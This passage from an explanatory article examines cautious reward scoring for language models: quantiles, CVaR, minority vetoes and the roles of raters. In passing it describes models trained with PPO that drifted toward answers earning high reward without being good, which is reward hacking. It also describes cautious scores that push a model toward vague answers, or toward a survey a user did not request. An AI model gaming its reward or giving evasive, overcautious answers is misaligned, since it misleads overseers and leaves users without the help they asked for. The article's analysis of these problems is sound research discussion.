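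An entropic score calculated directly from a few ratings or a small ensemble is too high on average, because small samples often miss the low scores. With two ratings of the divisive answer and $\beta = 1$, the average estimate is 1.34, about twice the true value of 0.68. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, and suggest CVaR when the distribution's tails are so heavy that the exponential average becomes unstable.

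### Bad judgments or bad answers

All the scores so far summarize how judgments of one answer vary. Researchers have also applied CVaR to how rewards vary across the answers a language model might write. This requires only an ordinary reward model that gives each answer a single score.

The two kinds of caution can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one language model always gives the divisive answer, while another half the time gives an answer everyone rates 0 and otherwise gives one everyone rates 4. A developer who is cautious about judgments scores each answer by its 0.1-quantile across raters. This score is always 0 for the first model and averages 2 for the second, so the developer prefers the second. A developer who is cautious about answers scores each answer by its mean rating and compares the worst tenth of each model's answers. These average 2 for the first model and 0 for the second,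 so this developer prefers the first.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to continue negative film reviews positively and toxic comments politely. The method scores a batch of answers and trains on all of them at first, then gradually drops the best until only those with the lowest rewards remain. The change is gradual because a model trained only on failures would have little chance to learn what a good answer looks like. The table gives the average scores of the small model GPT-2 on the most difficult prompts, where higher scores mean more positive or less toxic text.

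| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic text from the web (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain came with a small loss of fluency. On film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4 (lower perplexity means the model predicts well-written text better). With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the score on difficult reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single training run. A batch mixes answers to many prompts, so much of this method's effect may come from extra training on hard prompts rather than from fewer bad answers to each prompt.

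Training on the tail wastes data. Luo and Delage point out that with $\alpha = 0.1$ the usual method discards nine tenths of the samples. Learning can also stop altogether if the worst tenth all have the same reward, because each remaining sample is weighted by its distance below the $\alpha$-quantile, and every distance is then zero. Such ties are likely when scores are coarse.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, avoid discarding samples by using another formula for CVaR:

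$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - r,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

The best threshold $\eta$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, and the second term penalizes the average shortfall below it, divided by $\alpha$. Suppose 3 percent of a model's answers score 0 and the rest score 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best threshold is 4 and the average shortfall is 0.12, so the penalty is 1.2 and the result is $4 - 1.2 = 2.8$, the average of the worst tenth of the scores. A small network learns the threshold while the language model trains, and the method computes the tail average separately for each prompt.

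Their language model also receives $\alpha$ as an input, so users can change its caution without retraining. They trained it on five values of $\alpha$ and tested it on four others. On prompts that invite harmful answers, the worst fifth of its answers had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that fifth. A model trained for the worst nine tenths scored 5.57 on the same measure. These results are for a 70-million-parameter model, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Describing the desired caution in the prompt, without training, gave a score of 0.98.

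On film reviews, a model trained for the worst tenth of its answers scored higher on its worst fifth than one trained for the worst nine tenths (0.66 against 0.29). It scored lower on its worst four fifths (0.79 against 0.89), but results varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so this second difference could easily be chance.

The paper leaves open how to choose $\alpha$ and notes that other fields have no accepted procedure either. For distributions of human judgments, the choice also determines how much a small minority of raters can affect the score. With the 0.01-quantile, 2 percent of raters can give an answer the lowest possible score, but with the 0.1-quantile they have almost no effect.

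## What has optimizing for the low end achieved, and who pays for it?

Cautious scores have made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers and slightly better at choosing among candidate answers. The evidence comes from existing pairs of answers, benchmarks and other reward models, not from people judging the results. Cautious scores disadvantage anyone who would have gained from an answer that other people dislike, such as the students who need the Pell Grant.

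### Choosing between a safe answer and a harmful one

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 0.01-quantile on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one, and they counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also checked how often the model agreed with HH-RLHF's raters about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training judgments | Score used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
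|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

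Switching from the mean to the quantile cut harmful choices by a third for the mean-and-variance model and by more than half for the categorical model. The switch lowered the mean-and-variance model's accuracy on helpfulness by two points but did not lower the categorical model's.

Part of this improvement only offsets a problem the distributional models introduced, since both favoured harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did when scored by their mean. The Borda count may explain why, because it already lowers the scores of some contested answers, while a distributional model represents the disagreement as spread and leaves the mean high. Compared with the ordinary model trained on the same judgments, scoring by the quantile lowered the share of harmful choices by 4.8 percentage points for the mean-and-variance model and 11.7 for the categorical one.

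The test also provides little evidence about small minorities. Half the judgments in HH-RLHF concern harm, so in an accurate distribution even the 0.3-quantile of a helpful but harmful answer would be low. The models had to detect a conflict between two large groups of judgments. Developers who know which objective each rater applied can train a separate model for each objective and combine the scores as they like. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend the quantile for data in which nobody recorded the objective.

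They didn't train a language model on the quantile. Their reward models only had to choose between two existing answers, but a language model in training keeps writing new ones and drifts toward those whose low end the reward model overestimates.

### Training on a cautious score

Dorka did train language models this way. He first trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to imitate the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. He then trained one copy on a risk-averse exponential utility of the quantile model's distribution and the other on the mean. Answers from the first copy had higher predicted quantiles at levels from 0.05 to 0.25, and the two copies had similar predicted means.

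However, the reward model that supplied the training signal also scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that optimization raised the predicted low quantile without lowering the predicted mean. It doesn't test Dorka's conclusion that raters would find fewer answers terrible. Even if the predictions are accurate, the average low quantile can rise because 99 decent answers become slightly safer while one awful answer stays just as bad.

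*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also lowers rewards during training when human scores vary. However, its human scores are hand-crafted, and it mentions using a learned reward model only as a possible extension.

### Choosing among many candidates

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tests different quantiles in best-of-N. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and an anchored reward model trained on MultiPref picked the best of up to 64. UltraRM, a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, then graded the chosen answers. Lower quantiles led to higher average grades.

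UltraRM gives each answer a single score, so it can't be used to tell whether a dissatisfied minority became less dissatisfied. If caution raises the average grade, it is probably because the predicted spread helps identify answers whose mean the reward model overestimates. That is useful, but it guards against the reward model's errors rather than protecting the minority.

The same researchers trained language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The models trained on anchored rewards kept improving or held steady, as scored by UltraRM. Those trained on the Gaussian reward model without anchors, or on a Bradley-Terry reward model with majority labels, soon got worse because their answers earned high rewards without being good. These results aren't evidence for optimizing the low end, because the paper doesn't describe the training reward as a low quantile. The paper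 also doesn't list the Bradley-Terry model with soft labels among those that quickly got worse, so a single score per answer may be enough to avoid the decline.

Wang and colleagues ranked candidates by the mean of their diffusion model's samples minus 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked answer was the right choice.

| Test | Candidates | Ranked by mean | Ranked cautiously | Gain |
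|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with checkable answers | 2 | 51.21 | 51.27 | 0.06 |
| Five tasks with checkable answers | 8 | 56.24 | 56.40 | 0.17 |
| Five tasks with checkable answers | 32 | 57.64 | 57.80 | 0.16 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 3 | 62.49 | 62.79 | 0.30 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 3 | 68.23 | 68.61 | 0.38 |

The cautious score did better in all nine reported settings, but the largest gain was about four more correct choices in a thousand. The score was also only mildly cautious. For a normal distribution, it is the 0.34-quantile, and answer A would still beat B, 0.60 to 0.42.

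None of these experiments asked people to judge the outcome, and no test that did has been found. Such a test wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of ratings of an ordinary language model's answers are the lowest possible, and cautious training reduces that to 3 percent. About 1,500 independent ratings of each model would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The raters would have to include the people the caution is supposed to protect, and the developers would have to report the high ratings too, since caution makes those less common.

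### How small a minority can block an answer?

Suppose most raters give a clear answer a 4 and a minority give it a 0, while everyone gives a vague alternative a 2. The table shows roughly how large the minority must be for the vague answer to win.

| Score | Minority needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 50% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 15% |
| Entropic score, $\beta = 1$ | 12% |
| 0.1-quantile | 10% |
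| Average of the worst 10% | 5% |
| 0.01-quantile | 1% |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.5% |

Optimizing the 0.01-quantile gives one rater in a hundred a veto. If 3 percent of people give a 0 to any biology answer that treats evolution as a fact, a language model trained on an accurate 0.01-quantile would learn to be vague about evolution. A mean-and-variance model uses a normal curve, which smooths over small groups, so the minority would need to be about 4 percent to have the same effect.

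Raters would also have more reason to exaggerate. If 99 of 100 raters give an answer a 3 or more, the last rater can lower its mean by only 0.03 by switching from a 3 to a 0, but the same switch lowers its 0.01-quantile from 3 to 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned about catering to the most extreme preferences when ratings are averaged, and their warning applies even more to low quantiles.

Developers can answer the objection by using a higher quantile. At the 0.1-quantile, the 3 percent of raters who reject evolution don't affect the score, but neither do 3 percent who have noticed that an answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The ratings are the same in both cases, so any quantile that excludes the first group also excludes the second.

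### Bland answers and debated questions

Scoring answers by a low quantile favors those that offend nobody, regardless of how useful they are. The vague answer above therefore scores higher than a clear one that 98 percent of raters love. The HH-RLHF results only partly address this worry. They show that a reward model can be cautious without becoming much worse at recognizing helpful answers, but not how often a language model trained on the quantile would dodge ordinary questions.

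Optimizing for the low end doesn't always favor refusals. People who wanted help may give a refusal a 0, just as people who object to the request may give a 0 to an answer that complies. If every candidate gets the lowest mark from at least 1 percent of raters, all the candidates have the same 0.01-quantile, which then can't be used to choose between them.

Optimizing for the low end affects training only when some answers to a prompt divide people more than others do. Taking the same amount off every answer's score changes nothing, so disagreement about a question isn't enough to cause a problem. Answers that take a position usually divide people more than answers that avoid one.

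Optimizing for the low end can defeat the point of a request. Suppose a user asks for an opinion piece in favour of a higher minimum wage. A faithful piece might get a 4 from the 70 percent of raters who judge the writing or share the view, and a 1 from the 30 percent who oppose the policy. A survey of both sides might get a 2 from everyone. The opinion piece has the higher mean, 3.1 to 2, but the survey has the higher 0.1-quantile, 2 to 1. Optimizing for that quantile would give the user, who may never have rated anything, a survey they didn't ask for.

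### A benefit withheld or a loss prevented

In the college-admissions example, information about the Pell Grant lowers each richer student's utility by 0.1 and raises each poorer student's by 10. Whether a cautious chatbot should include it also depends on the poorer students' starting utility.

| | The grant is a bonus | The grant prevents a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Richer students, answer without the grant | 0 | 0 |
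| Richer students, answer with the grant | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Poorer students, answer without the grant | 0 | −10 |
| Poorer students, answer with the grant | 10 | 0 |
| Mean without the grant | 0 | −2.00 |
| Mean with the grant | 1.92 | −0.08 |
| 0.01-quantile without the grant | 0 | −10 |
| 0.01-quantile with the grant | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Including the grant information raises the mean by 1.92, whether the grant is a bonus or poorer students would lose their chance of college without the information. The 0.01-quantile is higher without the information in the first case, because leaving it out spares richer students a moment of boredom, and higher with it in the second.

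Comparisons can't show which column is correct. The right-hand column is the left-hand one with 10 subtracted from every poorer student's value for every answer, so each student still prefers the same answer by the same amount. Asking students how strongly they prefer an answer, or which of three answers is best, wouldn't help either.

Rating answers one at a time does set a baseline, but it may be the wrong one. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to mark down an answer that omits it. The student would notice the omission only when shown another answer that includes the grant, which is the one advantage comparisons have here.

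Developers could avoid the problem by measuring each person's loss relative to that person's best answer. Without the grant information, the largest loss is 10 in both columns. With it, the largest loss is 0.1, so a rule that minimizes the largest loss includes the information in both cases. But developers would need to know how each person rates both answers, on a scale that is comparable between people. The rule also lets the person with the most intense preference decide the outcome.

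### When one bad answer does grave harm

The case for a veto is strongest when an objection may reveal an error. Suppose 2 percent of answers about the dose of a medicine contain a dangerous mistake, 30 percent of raters notice the mistake when it is there, and 3 percent object by accident when it isn't. If ten raters judge an answer independently, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a mistake from the number who object.

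| Raters who object | Chance of a dangerous mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.08% |
| 1 of 10 | 1.1% |
| 2 of 10 | 13% |
| 3 of 10 | 68% |

If a correct answer does the reader 1 unit of good and a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm, the answer is worth giving only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.1 percent. So a single objection should block it, even though nine people are satisfied. If a mistake does only 10 units of harm, two objections should block the answer, and if it does 1 unit, three should.

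This argument justifies caution only when the possible harm is large, there is a hidden fact that raters might detect, and a safe alternative exists, such as telling the reader to ask a pharmacist. When people object to the tone of a joke, their objections aren't evidence of a hidden mistake.

### Is an objection a slip, a clue or a claim?

How much weight a minority deserves also depends on why developers ask raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' own judgment to more cases than the developers have time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose verdict gives developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree with it.

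| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | What a minority's objection means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developers | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | A departure from what the developers want |
| Evidence about a fact | Is the medication dose correct? | A possible sign of a mistake |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Part of the result |
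| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | A claim to a share in the decision |

If raters only extend the developers' judgment, a predicted spread is at best a sign of unclear instructions, and there is little reason to let the unhappiest 1 percent decide. Coyne sees the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, in this way. Its developers said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened out prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

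For questions of fact, such as the dosage example, Coyne thinks a simple yes-or-no verdict is usually enough, by the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge is independent and right more often than not, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right. But only 30 percent of raters notice the dosage mistake, so a majority of ten would catch it about 5 percent of the time, and adding more raters would make that less likely. Coyne's other recommendation, to choose raters for their expertise, therefore matters more than the rule for combining their votes.

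When developers want to know what a community finds offensive, the distribution of judgments is the answer. They should keep the share of raters who gave each judgment and not treat agreement between raters as a mark of quality. This use is the best reason to predict a distribution, but it isn't a reason to optimize the low end. If 4 percent of people find a word offensive, someone still has to decide whether 4 percent is too many.

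Raters' authority could in principle justify a veto, but Coyne argues that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers consent to be bound by them. The usual paid raters don't meet the first condition. To settle disputes, Coyne starts from majority rule, which people have more reason to accept when they can expect to be in the majority on other issues. A minority group could also get extra weight, but a veto for any 1 percent goes much further. Unlike a legislative veto, which leaves the old law in place, blocking a chatbot's answer means it has to give another, so the people who block an answer help choose its replacement.

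Mixing the roles causes what Coyne calls majoritarian collapse, in which a system ignores minority preferences that ought to count. Developers may want the public's views but remove outliers from the pool, treating dissent as a mistake. A cautious score can't correct for this, because the objections are no longer in the data. If vague instructions lead some raters to judge by what the company would want and others by what they personally like, the spread will partly reflect that confusion.

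Coyne mainly recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and treating each according to the role that suits it. For cautious scores, this would mean, for example, applying a low quantile to dangerous errors and a mean to style. In both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, length was the most common reason for contested pairs, so much of the caution in a low quantile of overall quality would instead go into avoiding answers that some people find too long or too short. Separate scores still have to be weighed against each other, and Coyne notes that developers must again decide whose judgment should settle the weights.

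### What to do instead of penalizing disagreement

When people disagree because they need different things, the chatbot can ask. Suppose that a question about family income costs every student 0.05, and the chatbot then mentions the grant only to those who need it. If the grant is a bonus, the average gain is

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.05 = 1.95$$

which is slightly more than the 1.92 from telling everyone. The worst result is −0.05 instead of −0.1. Yet the 0.01-quantile would still favour saying nothing, with a worst result of 0, so developers who want a chatbot to ask have to reward it for asking. WildBench's judge mostly did the opposite.

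Presenting several views works well when informed people disagree on a question and the user wants an overview. It doesn't suit the opinion piece, and it would be dangerous in the medicine example, where one of the two doses is wrong.

Developers can also leave contested answers out of training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this for a method in which a language model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those with above-average rewards. If two AI judges strongly disagree about an answer, it receives the average reward of the group's other, less contested answers. Suppose the judges agree on scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three answers, but one gives a fourth answer a 1 and the other gives it a 5. Averaging the judges' scores would put the fourth answer 0.75 above the group's mean, so training would encourage it, while taking the lower score would put it 0.75 below,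 so training would discourage it. The substitution gives it a 2, which equals the group's mean, so the answer has no effect on training.

This prevents the majority from simply winning and the minority from having a veto, but it isn't neutral, because the language model keeps its earlier behavior. A model that rarely mentioned the Pell Grant will still rarely mention it. The method also uses AI judges, whose disagreement is only a rough guide to where people disagree.

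The remaining option is to send contested cases to people. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a predicted spread is more useful for choosing those cases than for adjusting scores. On RMB, they set aside the 30 percent of cases where their model's samples gave the least clear result.

| RMB test | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the clearest 70% | Implied accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
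| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.8 | 88.1 | 64 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 74.0 | 78.5 | 63 |
| Helpfulness, best of several | 65.7 | 72.2 | 51 |
| Harmlessness, best of several | 61.2 | 68.2 | 45 |

The gains on the remaining cases are 4.6 to 7.3 points, compared with at most 0.38 from the cautious ranking, but someone has to judge the other 30 percent. No company can do that for every conversation, but it can for a sample of training prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did when they read the 50 most suspicious prompts in WildBench. A reader can see what each dispute is about, then send one about a wrong dose to a pharmacist, settle one about length with a style guide, and consult a wider group of people when the dispute is about whether to help at all.
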